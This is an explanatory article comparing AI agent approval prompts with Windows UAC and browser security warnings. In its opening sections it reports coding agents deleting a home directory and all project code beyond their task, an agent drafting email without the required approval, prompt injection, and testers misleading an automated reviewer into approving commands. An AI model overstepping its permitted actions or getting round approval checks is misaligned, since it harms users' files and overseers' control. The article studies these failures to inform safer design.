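# Permission prompts on phones, browsers and desktop computers as precedent for AI agents

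## How permission prompts work and how to judge them

A permission prompt is a dialog that stops an action until a person allows or refuses it. Desktop operating systems, browsers and phones have shown these prompts for about twenty years, for example before a program changes system settings or an app reads the phone's location. AI agents now show them too, often dozens of times a day, before they run commands, edit files or send messages. Researchers have measured how people respond to prompts and whether those responses protect them.

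For example, a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why a test fails in a web project and to clean up afterwards. The session runs in Manual mode, one of several permission modes that determine which actions run, which the program blocks and which need approval. In Manual mode, only reading goes ahead without approval, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Claude Code opens a dozen files without a prompt, then asks to run `npm test`, the command that starts the project's tests. The developer can allow it once, refuse it, or choose "don't ask again", which permanently covers that command in that project folder, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Claude Code then proposes an edit to a source file, for which "don't ask again" lasts only until the session ends. Last, it asks to run `rm -r tmp`, which deletes a folder of what look like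 leftovers.

These prompts look alike but give the developer very different information on which to base a decision. The edit prompt previews the changed lines. The test prompt shows only `npm test`, which runs whatever script the project's configuration file names. The deletion prompt names the folder but doesn't list its contents, so the developer can't tell from it whether `tmp` holds the only copy of the sample data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security, finds that most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative form in use.

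### Why an agent needs limits

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Each action it requests, such as running a command, reading a file or sending an email, is a tool call. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, the harness, finds the tool call in that text, asks the user for permission if its settings require it, executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe sessions with hundreds of such rounds on the user's own computer, with the user's privileges.

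Those privileges create the risk. An agent can delete any folder the developer can, and it can usually read the keys the developer uses to log in to other machines. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Ordinary mistakes were the most common problem. In 130 reports, the model took an action that did not match what the user wanted. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is shorthand for that directory. Another case was an example of overreach, which means going beyond the task the user assigned. The agent had instructions to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

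Malicious software is a different danger. A project may depend on a package that an attacker has tampered with, and when the agent builds the project, the package can copy the user's login keys while the prompt shows a harmless-looking build command. Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means writing instructions into material the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report. The model may follow these instructions as if they came from the user. Prompt injection was a cause in 21 of the reports. People are more likely to post about failures such as a wiped disk than about uneventful sessions, so the collection shows how things go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

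Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs, would prevent much of this damage, but it is hard to apply to agents. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that an agent can use only the tools and data it knows about, so developers tend to expose everything to it. In their example, an agent booking a flight needs a name and a date of birth, but a buggy or malicious reservation tool can direct it to send a passport number as well, even for a domestic trip.

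### Who decides, when, and knowing what

Long before AI agents, Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "prescript" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* for a rule that allows for human judgment before a program gets access. A permission prompt fits this description, but interrupting the user at the moment of action is only one way to decide what a program may do.

| Way of deciding | Who decides | When | With what information |
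|---|---|---|---|
| Install-time permission | The user | Once, before installation or first run | A list of the access the program wants |
| Runtime permission | The user | While the program runs, usually when it first needs the access | The request, plus whatever the user is doing at that moment |
| Standing rule | The user or an administrator | In advance, for a class of later actions | A description of the class, but no actual case |
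| Automated review | A model or classifier | Just before an action | The proposed action, some of the session's history and a written policy |
| Sandbox | Whoever configures its limits | Before the program acts | The files and network addresses it may need, but not the purpose of each action |

Android has used both install-time and runtime permission, the two arrangements at the top of the table. According to the Android Open Source Project, users of version 5.1 and earlier granted an app's dangerous permissions when they installed it, and from version 6.0 they granted them while the app was running. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* now uses "install-time" for minor permissions that the system grants automatically. Asking at installation works only if the developer can list in advance what the program will need, while asking at runtime works only if the requests are few. Wu and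 colleagues argue that agents meet neither condition, because an agent works out what it needs as it goes along and may need a lot.

A standing rule decides in advance whether a class of later actions is always allowed, needs approval each time or is never allowed. In Claude Code, a user can allow every command that begins with `git commit`, which records changes locally, and forbid every command that begins with `git push`, which sends them to a shared server. Prohibitions take precedence. These rules match the text of a command and not its effect, so blocking `rm`, which deletes files, does not block the equivalent instruction in Python. Rules can also be far too broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI had allowed all commands beginning with `python`, which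 is close to allowing everything. A scoped grant is narrower because it limits permission to a stated file, folder, recipient, purpose or period. For example, a user might let an agent give a passport number to one airline for one booking.

Automated review replaces the person with a model or classifier. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a separate reviewer agent can judge a request in light of the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact. It can review hundreds of requests a day without delaying anyone much. It can also be wrong, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands. Users may not notice that a model made the decision. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without a prompt, although they had set that permission to "Needs approval".

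A sandbox enforces a limit on what a program can reach, whatever anyone approves, and does not judge individual requests. In OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. By default, Codex can write only in the current project folder and temporary directories, and its commands have no network access. This avoids many prompts. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and only 720 would have interrupted a user. However, an agent can still ruin every writable file inside the sandbox, and some legitimate work fails there. Many harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, so the outcome depends on a prompt after all.

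How far to rely on any of these barriers depends partly on what its maker has promised. Microsoft publishes a list of security boundaries for Windows, which separate code and data with different levels of trust. If someone finds a way through one and the flaw is severe enough, the company intends to fix it with a security update. It makes no such commitment for a long list of other protections, which it calls defence in depth. A prompt that isn't a security boundary can still prevent plenty of accidents, but nobody has promised to stop malicious software from getting round it.

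### What an approval rate can show

The easiest thing to measure about a prompt is its approval rate, the share of permission prompts that people allow. (Studies of browser warnings use a similar measure, the click-through rate, which is the share of displayed warnings that people override.) Many people may well approve prompts by reflex, but a high approval rate can't establish that they do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex.

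Let h be the harmful share of requests, and a the share of harmless requests that people approve. Let d be the detection rate, the share of harmful requests that they refuse. Then

approval rate = (1 − h)a + h(1 − d)

The term (1 − h)a is the share of requests that are harmless and approved, and h(1 − d) is the share that are harmful and approved. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful, and the user approves all the harmless ones, so that h = 0.005 and a = 1. A user who also refuses all 5 harmful requests has an approval rate of 99.5%. A user who approves everything has no protection, but their approval rate is only half a percentage point higher, at 100%.

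Real users also refuse harmless requests, perhaps because they would rather do the job another way, so the approval rate does not show whether they refused the harmful ones. A user who approves 97% of the 1,000 requests has refused 30, which might include all 5 harmful ones or none of them.

A high approval rate is evidence of carelessness on its own only if harmful requests are more common than refusals. Users can't refuse more harmful requests than they refuse in total, so d, the share of harmful requests they refuse, can be at most (1 − approval rate)/h, where h is the share of all requests that are harmful. If one request in ten were harmful, a user who approved 97% of requests could be catching at most 30% of the harmful ones, which would be careless. If 5 in 1,000 were harmful, the ceiling would be above 100%, so the user could be catching all of them. For coding agents in everyday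 use, it seems unlikely that harmful requests are more common than refusals, though nobody has a good figure for h.

A high approval rate on ordinary requests doesn't mean that a reviewer will also approve dangerous ones. OpenAI's reviewer agent approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox, all of which users had approved. But it refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent was about to do something overeager, such as transferring data nobody had meant to send or making an irreversible change. Trębacz and colleagues built the synthetic cases because their own traffic contained too few dangerous situations to test the reviewer on.

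The same reasoning applies to human reviewers. To measure protection, researchers must either plant harmful requests and count the refusals or count the damage that occurs. Anthropic did both for Claude Code, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) planted overreach in a simulated day of agent work. One weakness of planting is that people in a test know their own files are safe and may approve requests more freely than they would at home. A detection rate also means little without the rate at which users refuse harmless requests, because a user who refuses everything detects every harmful request but gets no work done.

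### What to look for in each case

For every system in the cases that follow, the practical questions are how many prompts people get, whether they understand them, what share of harmful requests they refuse, and how much harm results.

The number of prompts matters because each one takes time and repetition reduces users' attention. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, and experimenters have observed it with security warnings. Approval fatigue means that users review permission prompts less carefully as the number of prompts grows. Some users then stop reviewing them altogether. In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered, actions were approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

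Understanding is harder to establish, because people don't reliably report their own attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. In the full sample, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents do, while 62.6% said they sometimes doubt whether agents do what they claim. The figures for careful reading and full understanding are probably too high. Even careful reading may not be enough, because a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

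A good detection rate requires people to pay attention and understand the request, and it varies with the kind of request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they were less willing to allow deletion. A harmful command that looks like a test run doesn't prompt the same caution, so the choice of planted requests can greatly change the measured rate.

The amount of harm depends on whether a harmful request is detected, what it can access if it is missed, and whether anyone can undo the damage. One of the practitioners interviewed relies on backups and version control to make deletions recoverable, which makes a hasty approval much less harmful. There is no comparable way to undo a password leak. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, 40% involved data that the user could not fully recover. Some harm is never counted because nobody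 notices it. Even among the reports that recorded whether the user had noticed, 8% involved a user who had not, typically because the agent had silently passed credentials to an attacker.

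## Windows User Account Control

User Account Control (UAC) is a Windows feature that asks for approval before a program makes a change affecting the whole computer, such as installing software or turning off the firewall. Microsoft introduced it in Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, and Windows 11 still uses it by default. Many Vista users disliked it. In 2008 and 2009, Microsoft published data on how many prompts people saw, which programs caused them and how people answered. It used the data to redesign UAC for Windows 7.

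### How a request reached the user

Windows has two main kinds of account. An administrator can change anything on the machine. A standard user can't make system-wide changes, even by accident, which is why companies commonly give their employees standard accounts. But outside companies and families with parental controls, 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights, according to *User Account Control*, a 2008 post by Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of core operating system development. Windows made the first account an administrator because every machine needs one, and people also expected to be in control of their own computers.

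Before UAC, any program run from an administrator account could change anything on the machine, whether the program was malicious or just badly written. Software makers came to rely on this, and many programs didn't work properly on a standard account. Microsoft wanted UAC to get software working with standard rights and to tell people when a program was about to change the system.

In Vista, someone who logs on as an administrator gets two security tokens, which are records of the user's identity and rights. Windows attaches a token to every running program and checks it when the program tries to open a file or change a setting. One of the administrator's tokens carries standard user rights, and the other full administrator rights. Programs normally start with the standard token, so a browser or a game can do no more than it could on a standard account.

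Suppose the user opens an installer for a photo editor. The installer has to write to a folder that all accounts share, which requires administrator rights. Windows detects this, dims the screen and shows a prompt on the secure desktop, a separate display that other programs can't draw on or click. On the normal desktop, malicious software could show a fake prompt or answer the real one. If the user clicks Continue, Windows starts the installer with the full token, a step called elevation. If the user cancels, the installer doesn't run.

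The user approves a program, not a particular change, so an elevated installer can alter anything on the machine until it closes.

A standard user sees a similar prompt but has to supply an administrator's password, smart card PIN or fingerprint. On a family computer, a parent can type the password before a child installs a game. A company can instead have Windows refuse the request with a short message.

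### What Microsoft measured in Vista

The prompts had their clearest effect on software makers. Many programs requested administrator rights they didn't need, for example to save their settings in a shared folder, and Vista interrupted users with a prompt every time such a program started. Makers could end the interruptions by rewriting their programs to work with ordinary rights. In the first months after Vista's release, Microsoft counted 775,312 different programs that triggered prompts. By August 2008, the count of programs and tasks had fallen 78%, to 168,149.

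The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the counts come from people who had agreed to send usage data to Microsoft, and Fathi doesn't say whether the two periods covered similar numbers of machines. The share of sessions with at least one prompt also fell, from 50% to 33% with Vista's first service pack, a large bundle of updates. A session lasted from logon to logoff, or 24 hours at most. Some of that fall would have happened anyway because, as Fathi points out, people install most of their software when a computer is new and see fewer prompts as it ages.

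Still, this benefit didn't depend on anyone reading a prompt. An attacker who takes over a program running with ordinary rights can do less damage, even if the computer's owner clicks Continue without looking.

Microsoft was slower to fix its own software. Windows caused about 40% of all prompts. Its components accounted for 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts in the original Vista and 29 after the service pack. Microsoft had removed some of its prompts by then, but the Windows count rose because other companies had also cut theirs. Some prompts were duplicates. Users who ran a program downloaded through Internet Explorer often got a browser warning, followed immediately by a UAC prompt about the same program.

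Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in Vista and 91% after the service pack. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit, and researchers have since tested this directly in laboratory experiments on repeated warnings. The approval rates alone can't confirm it, because users refused about one prompt in ten and probably far fewer than that were harmful. If fewer prompts made people choosier, one might expect the approval rate to fall as prompts became less common, but it rose slightly. However, the mix of programs behind the prompts had also changed.

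A Microsoft laboratory study gave better evidence of a problem. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a UAC dialog, and some didn't remember seeing one at all. For Windows 7, designers tried dialogs that highlighted verified publishers, gave the origin of the file and asked a more meaningful question. In a test of these dialogs, 83% of participants could explain why the dialog had appeared. Fathi doesn't give the number of participants in either test. He also doesn't report a test of whether people who understood the new dialogs were better at refusing harmful requests, which was the ultimate purpose of the redesign.

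### The quieter default in Windows 7

Some experienced users turned UAC off because of the prompts. Vista offered only two settings, every prompt or none. Windows 7 added two settings in between, which Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes.

| Setting in Windows 7 | When a program tries to change the system | When the user changes a Windows setting | Where the prompt appears |
|---|---|---|---|
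| Always notify (as in Vista) | Prompt | Prompt | Secure desktop |
| Notify only when programs try to make changes (the default) | Prompt | No prompt | Secure desktop |
| The same, without the secure desktop | Prompt | No prompt | Normal desktop |
| Never notify | No prompt | No prompt | Nowhere |

The new default addressed a common complaint. One Vista user had objected to confirming "what I just told the computer to do", and someone who opens a control panel to change a setting has already decided to change it. Programs from other companies still needed approval for actions such as installing software. To remove the other prompts, Microsoft let certain Windows components gain administrator rights automatically.

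Microsoft tested the default before choosing it. *Update on UAC*, a February 2009 post by Microsoft senior vice president DeVaan, describes a test in which ordinary users tried an early build of Windows 7, half with "Always Notify" and half with a quieter setting. People who saw more than two prompts in a session found them irritating and felt that they interfered with using the computer. A session meant a day or the time from switching on to switching off, whichever was shorter. The chance that a session would exceed two prompts was about 15% with "Always Notify" and about 4% with the quieter setting.

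Microsoft also compared how many people in each group had malware removed from their machines by Defender, its anti-malware program, and found no meaningful difference. DeVaan gives neither the infection rates nor the number of people, and infections may have been so rare that the trial would have missed a real difference. The comparison also leaves out any malware that Defender could not recognize.

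Both groups still got a prompt before a program could install software for the whole machine, so the trial tested only the extra prompts for changes to Windows settings. It gives some reason to think those prompts added little protection, but it can't show how much protection the remaining prompts gave.

### Why Microsoft said UAC was not a security boundary

In early 2009, during the public beta of Windows 7, the blogger Long Zheng demonstrated a flaw in the new default UAC level. Windows treated a change to that level like any other change to a Windows setting, so it didn't show a prompt. A program could operate the settings panel as if it were the user and turn off all later prompts.

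DeVaan replied that this was not a vulnerability, because malicious software would already have to be running on the machine and nobody had shown a way for it to get there without the user's consent. He also wrote that "UAC is not a security boundary", which in Microsoft's usage means that the company doesn't promise to fix every way to bypass it. He argued that UAC helps most by asking before a user installs software. The prompts help much less once malware is running, because clever malware avoids operations that require elevation. It can still copy the user's documents, for example, since that takes only ordinary rights.

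Many commenters on the post accepted that UAC was not a complete defence and wanted only a prompt when the UAC level itself changed. People rarely change it, so the extra prompt would hardly ever push a session over two prompts. One commenter compared it to requiring people to enter their old password before setting a new one. Another defended Microsoft, arguing that almost every installer asks for administrator rights anyway, and that a malicious installer that gets them has no need to switch UAC off. That is true of installers, but a program that has never asked for elevation could use the flaw to get rights the user had never approved, so the critics had the better argument.

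Microsoft gave way within days. DeVaan and Steven Sinofsky, who led Windows engineering, announced two changes for the next test version. The settings panel would run with elevated rights, so that ordinary programs couldn't operate it, and any change to the UAC level would trigger a prompt. But Windows 7 still elevated many other components automatically, and attackers kept finding ways to misuse this.

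DeVaan thought that the most effective protection against malware was a standard account, and he expected more people to use one as more software worked without administrator rights. *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (2010), by Sara Motiee, Kirstie Hawkey and Konstantin Beznosov, found little sign of this in a user study and interviews with 45 Vista and Windows 7 users. All 45 used an administrator account, so they relied on the prompts rather than the stronger protection of a standard account. 91% were unaware of the benefits of standard accounts or the risks of administrator ones, and the researchers concluded that 69% were not using UAC correctly. The sample is too small for exact percentages, but the results fit Microsoft's own finding that most home machines had only an administrator account.

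### Administrator protection

Microsoft plans to replace this design with Administrator protection, a Windows 11 feature that changes how Windows grants administrator rights when a user approves a prompt. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) explains the weakness the feature addresses. Under UAC, the two tokens belong to the same user and share one profile, which includes the user's files and part of the registry, the database where Windows keeps settings. A program with ordinary rights can therefore alter something that an elevated program later reads and trusts, which lets malware gain administrator rights without showing a prompt.

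With Administrator protection, the user has only ordinary rights after logging on. When a program needs more, Windows asks the user to approve the request and confirm their identity through Windows Hello with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Windows then creates an administrator token from a hidden account that it manages itself. This account has its own files and registry section, so malware running as the user can't easily tamper with what the elevated program reads. Windows gives the token to that one program and destroys it when the program closes, so the next administrative task requires a new approval. Windows components can no longer elevate automatically.

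These changes make silent elevation much harder, but they don't help someone who approves a malicious installer. They also inconvenience users. An elevated program saves documents by default in the hidden account's folders, where the user may not think to look. A dark theme set in Notepad doesn't carry over to an elevated Notepad. Microsoft doesn't support running Visual Studio, its programming tool, with elevated rights while the feature is on. It also warns that users may be prompted more often, because the feature removes automatic elevation, which Microsoft introduced in Windows 7 to reduce the number of prompts.

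The release has been slow. In May 2025 Microsoft said it aimed to turn the feature on by default "very soon", but in January 2026 it announced it had disabled the feature everywhere because of a reliability problem. The feature returned for testers on 6 March, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026), and a wider rollout began with an optional update on 27 August. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) says the feature is now available, including on Windows 11 Home, but is off by default. Most people with administrator accounts therefore still get the older UAC prompt unless they or their employer change the setting.

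Users' early experiences were mixed. In replies to Brink's tutorial on a Windows forum, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, some users reported that software from AMD, Logitech and Intel now prompted them for administrator rights, in some cases as soon as they logged on. Two found the feature switched on after the August update, though they had not enabled it. These are anecdotes from enthusiasts, but they suggest that some well-known companies still write software that relies on administrator rights, nearly twenty years after Vista.

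In 2025, Microsoft said that Administrator protection's separate account made elevation a security boundary, unlike in UAC. But its release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), state that Administrator protection "is not classified as a formal security boundary". They describe it as hardening against attacks that gain extra rights, and don't explain the change.

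Under the new wording, Microsoft no longer commits to fixing every flaw that lets an attacker bypass the feature, but that doesn't mean it ignores them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database run by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a high-severity bypass that required access to the machine. Microsoft had fixed it in newer builds before the August rollout. In its documentation, Microsoft still promises that malware can no longer silently acquire administrator rights, which is a stronger claim than it makes in its release notes.

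### Consent prompts for apps and AI agents

Neither UAC nor Administrator protection stops a program from reading the user's own documents or turning on the camera, because a program needs only ordinary user rights to do either. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a separate plan to cover such access in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent*. Under the plan, Windows will prompt the user when an app tries to use files, the camera, the microphone or other sensitive resources, much as phones do with runtime permissions. It will also ask before an app installs other software the user didn't intend to install. Users will be able to see which apps have access and withdraw it later.

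Microsoft said it made the plan because users were increasingly finding that apps had overridden their settings, installed extra software or altered Windows without their knowledge. The plan also covers AI agents, which will have to make their behaviour more visible to users and administrators. Microsoft announced no dates, but it promised a gradual rollout that would begin by showing people what apps and agents do. It also said that well-behaved existing apps would continue to work.

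By late 2026, part of this had reached test versions of Windows. Before then, people could set camera and microphone access separately for each Microsoft Store app, but traditional desktop programs shared a single switch. TechRadar's *'Huge changes are coming to Windows 11 privacy'* reported in August that an experimental build had separate controls for each desktop program. These controls reached the Beta channel, a more settled stage of public testing, on 30 October, according to Huculak's *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade, but Microsoft rolls back new* (2026). In that build, a desktop program must request permission the first time it needs the camera, the microphone or the user's location.

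Programs that already had access keep it, so people who install the update won't face many new prompts at once. They also won't be asked about programs they never knowingly approved, so they would have to look through the settings to refuse them access. Some prompts and lists may be hard to interpret because a program that relies on shared Windows components can appear under an unexpected name. The October build's new prompts don't cover files or unwanted extra software, although the February plan included both.

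The second part of the February announcement, Windows Baseline Security Mode, would by default let only properly signed apps, services and drivers run. A signature lets Windows check who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since. Users and administrators could make exceptions for particular apps. In November, *Windows 11 will finally tell you which essential security protections your PC* (Huculak, 2026) described a more modest feature in testing, a security baseline that checks whether essential protections are on and lists any that are missing.

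Windows already had a consent prompt for AI agents before the February plan. *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access* (Mills, 2026) reports that since December 2025 an agent has needed the user's permission to open six personal folders, and that permission for one agent doesn't carry over to another. The permission covers all six folders together, so a person who wants an agent to sort the files in one of them also has to give it access to five that the task doesn't need.

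The August 2026 update added two more controls that don't depend on the user's answer to a prompt. One is a sandbox for coding agents and model-written code, in which a policy limits their access to files, the network and the screen. The other, still a preview, lets authorized software mark a program as belonging to an agent. Windows protects the mark and passes it on to any program that the marked one starts. Agents often run ordinary tools, and the mark lets Windows distinguish those runs from the user's own.

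## Browser warnings about certificates and malicious sites

Browsers show two kinds of full-page warning. A certificate warning appears when the browser can't confirm that its connection to a site is private. A malware or phishing warning appears when the address is on a list of sites that spread malicious software or imitate other sites to steal passwords. Most of these pages let the user continue to the site, so they work as permission prompts. Early laboratory studies gave the impression that nearly everybody clicks through. Later records of millions of real decisions showed click-through rates from 7% to 70%, depending on the warning and the browser.

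### What a certificate warning means

When someone opens an "https" address, the browser encrypts the traffic and checks the site's identity. The site presents a certificate, a file in which an organization called a certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to that address. The browser checks that it trusts the authority, that the address matches and that the certificate is in date. If a check fails, the browser stops and shows a warning. Researchers often call this an SSL warning, after an older name for the encryption protocol.

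Certificate checks are meant to catch someone on the network between the user and the site, such as a thief on a café's Wi-Fi, who pretends to be the site and reads the traffic. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that Syrians saw certificate warnings when their telecommunications ministry allegedly attacked connections to Facebook, and that people in China saw them during attacks on connections to Google and GitHub. Because the attacker is on the network, a site's good reputation doesn't make a warning safe to ignore. Banks rarely let their certificates lapse, so a warning on a bank's site is more suspicious than one on a chess club's.

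Most certificate warnings have more mundane causes. A site's owner may forget to renew a certificate, or buy one for `www.example.com` that doesn't cover `example.com`. An office printer may use a certificate that it signed itself. The user's computer or network can also cause warnings. If a laptop's clock is three years slow, a certificate issued last month appears not yet valid. Felt's slides for a talk, also called *Improving SSL warnings*, add Wi-Fi log-in pages, anti-virus software, root certificates missing from the browser's list of trusted authorities, and equipment at schools and employers.

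Browsers usually can't tell these faults from an attack, so they show a warning and leave the decision to the user (Akhawe and Felt, *Alice in Warningland*, 2013). Nobody knows how many certificate warnings come from real attacks, but Weinberger and Felt (*A Week to Remember*, 2016) believe that false alarms are much more common. Malware and phishing warnings are far more reliable. Chrome and Firefox both base them on Google's Safe Browsing list, and Akhawe and Felt treat its error rate as negligible.

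### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Suppose that one certificate warning in 10,000 comes from an attack, and that turning back from a harmless site costs the user a dollar's worth of time and trouble. Someone who heeds all 10,000 warnings gives up $9,999 to avoid one attack, which is worth it only if the attack would have cost more than that. Let p be the share of warnings that come from attacks, L the loss from an attack and c the cost of turning back from a harmless site. Heeding the warnings pays when

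pL > (1 − p)c

Ignoring a browser warning makes sense for a library catalogue, because the loss from an attack would be tiny. For a bank account or a dissident's email, the loss could be enormous, and an attack is probably more likely too.

Studying each warning before deciding also takes a lot of time. If one warning in 10,000 signals a real attack, a user who spends 20 seconds on each will read for about 56 hours per attack. Felt and colleagues found that most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, and a user who saw one a month would encounter a real attack about once in 800 years. The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, but the conclusion holds for any rate that is low enough.

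*So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, argues that people who reject security advice are often behaving rationally, because following it takes effort from everyone while the harm it prevents falls on a few. Herley valued one hour of all American internet users' time at about $2.6 billion, so even a small daily chore could cost more than the crime it was meant to stop. Certificate warnings were his starkest example because, as far as he could determine, every one that users saw was a false alarm. Phishers had little reason to trigger them, since a fake bank page without encryption has no certificate to check.

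The Syrian and Chinese cases show that "every one" is too strong as a general rule. Herley's calculation also counts only the attacks that happen, while some of the benefit of certificate warnings comes from deterring attacks. If everyone ignored the warnings, intercepting bank traffic in cafés would become much more attractive. This deterrence is a good reason for browser makers to want people to heed the warnings, but it does little for someone who just wants to look up a library book.

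### Two laboratory studies

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, tested phishing warnings by staging an attack. They told 60 participants in Pittsburgh that the study was about online shopping. The participants used their own cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item on eBay. After each purchase, the researchers posed as the shop in an email that threatened to cancel the order unless the buyer followed a link. All but two clicked at least one link.

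| What the browser showed | Participants | Gave details to a fake site |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firefox 2 warning that blocked the page | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7 warning that blocked the page | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7 warning that only informed | 10 | 9 |
| No warning | 10 | 9 |

The warning that only informed users did no better than no warning. It was a small box that could take five seconds to appear, and typing dismissed it. Six of the ten people who should have seen it missed it at least once because they were looking at the keyboard or the log-in form.

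Both blocking warnings helped, but Internet Explorer's looked much like the same browser's certificate warning. Half the people in the Internet Explorer group thought they had seen their warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group, and people who recognized a warning were more likely to ignore it. One participant said the Internet Explorer warning "looked like warnings I see at work which I know to ignore". False alarms about certificates had apparently made people less likely to heed a more reliable warning. Participants used whichever browser they already preferred, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, though Egelman and colleagues found none in age, gender or internet use.

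Users could obey the warning without much understanding. Two Internet Explorer users didn't read it and thought the site was broken. They closed the page, went back to the email and clicked the link again four or five times, but didn't lose their passwords.

In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) studied certificate warnings through a survey of 409 people and a laboratory experiment with 100 others. Participants in the experiment looked up information online and saw one of five warnings, three from existing browsers and two designed by the researchers. On a bank's site, 90% of people using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3. On a university library's site, the rates were 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3. Firefox 3 required several steps to continue, and some participants found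 them so confusing that they asked to switch browsers, so its lower rates don't purely reflect greater caution.

The new designs did better than existing warnings, but too many people still took risks with every warning. Sunshine and colleagues concluded that browsers should block unsafe connections outright and stop warning in harmless situations. But the problem is probably smaller outside the laboratory. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

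### What people did at home

Akhawe and Felt used field data rather than a laboratory study. In May and June 2013, they counted 25,405,944 warnings in Chrome and Firefox, using data from people who had agreed to share it.

| Warning | Firefox click-through rate | Chrome click-through rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly every malware and phishing warning is correct, so these click-through rates are, unusually, a fair guide to protection. People turned back from roughly 77% to 93% of the dangerous pages, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that users click through everything. Chrome's malware rate is the least certain of the four because it varied between 11% and 25% from week to week. Chrome blocked a whole page if one advertisement on it came from a listed address, whereas Firefox silently blocked only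 the advertisement. Chrome users may therefore have doubted warnings about sites they trusted.

The certificate figures can't be used as a guide in the same way, because so many of those warnings are false alarms. Firefox's 33.0% also comes from only about 11,000 warnings, all in pre-release versions, whose users tend to be more technical than average.

Some users did seem inattentive. Of those who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning, 47% decided within 1.5 seconds, whereas 47% of those who turned back decided within 3.5 seconds. Users opened the explanation link on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings. They also overrode the most common error, an untrusted certificate authority, faster and more often than other errors. Warning fatigue may explain this, but users may also have learned that this error is usually harmless.

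Other behaviour suggests that at least some people considered the warnings. Chrome users overrode 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted certificate authority but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. When Firefox users confirmed an override in a second dialog, 21.3% unticked the box that would have made it permanent. Technical skill didn't obviously make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux, presumably a more technical group, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, against 8.9% on Windows, although Linux offers no protection against a fake log-in page.

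### Safer choices without better understanding

Chrome's high click-through rate prompted Google to redesign its certificate warning. Felt and colleagues wanted people to understand the danger or at least to turn back. They replaced a paragraph about certificates and operating systems with a plain statement that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. They made the button for leaving the site bright blue and put the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced".

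Short surveys tested the new wording alongside the text of four existing warnings and drew 7,537 responses. One question asked whether ignoring the error while checking email might lead to malware or to a hacker reading the email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, up from 37.7% with Chrome's old text but no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Another question asked what a hacker could see after someone ignored a warning on a bank's site. With either text, 18% chose only bank statements, while most people thought everything on the list was exposed, including the documents on their computer.

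A month-long trial in pre-release versions of Chrome, with about 4,000 to 4,600 warnings for each design, separated the wording from the layout.

| Text | Layout | Turned back |
|---|---|---:|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The layout accounted for nearly all the change. After Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% around the new year, so novelty can't fully explain the rise.

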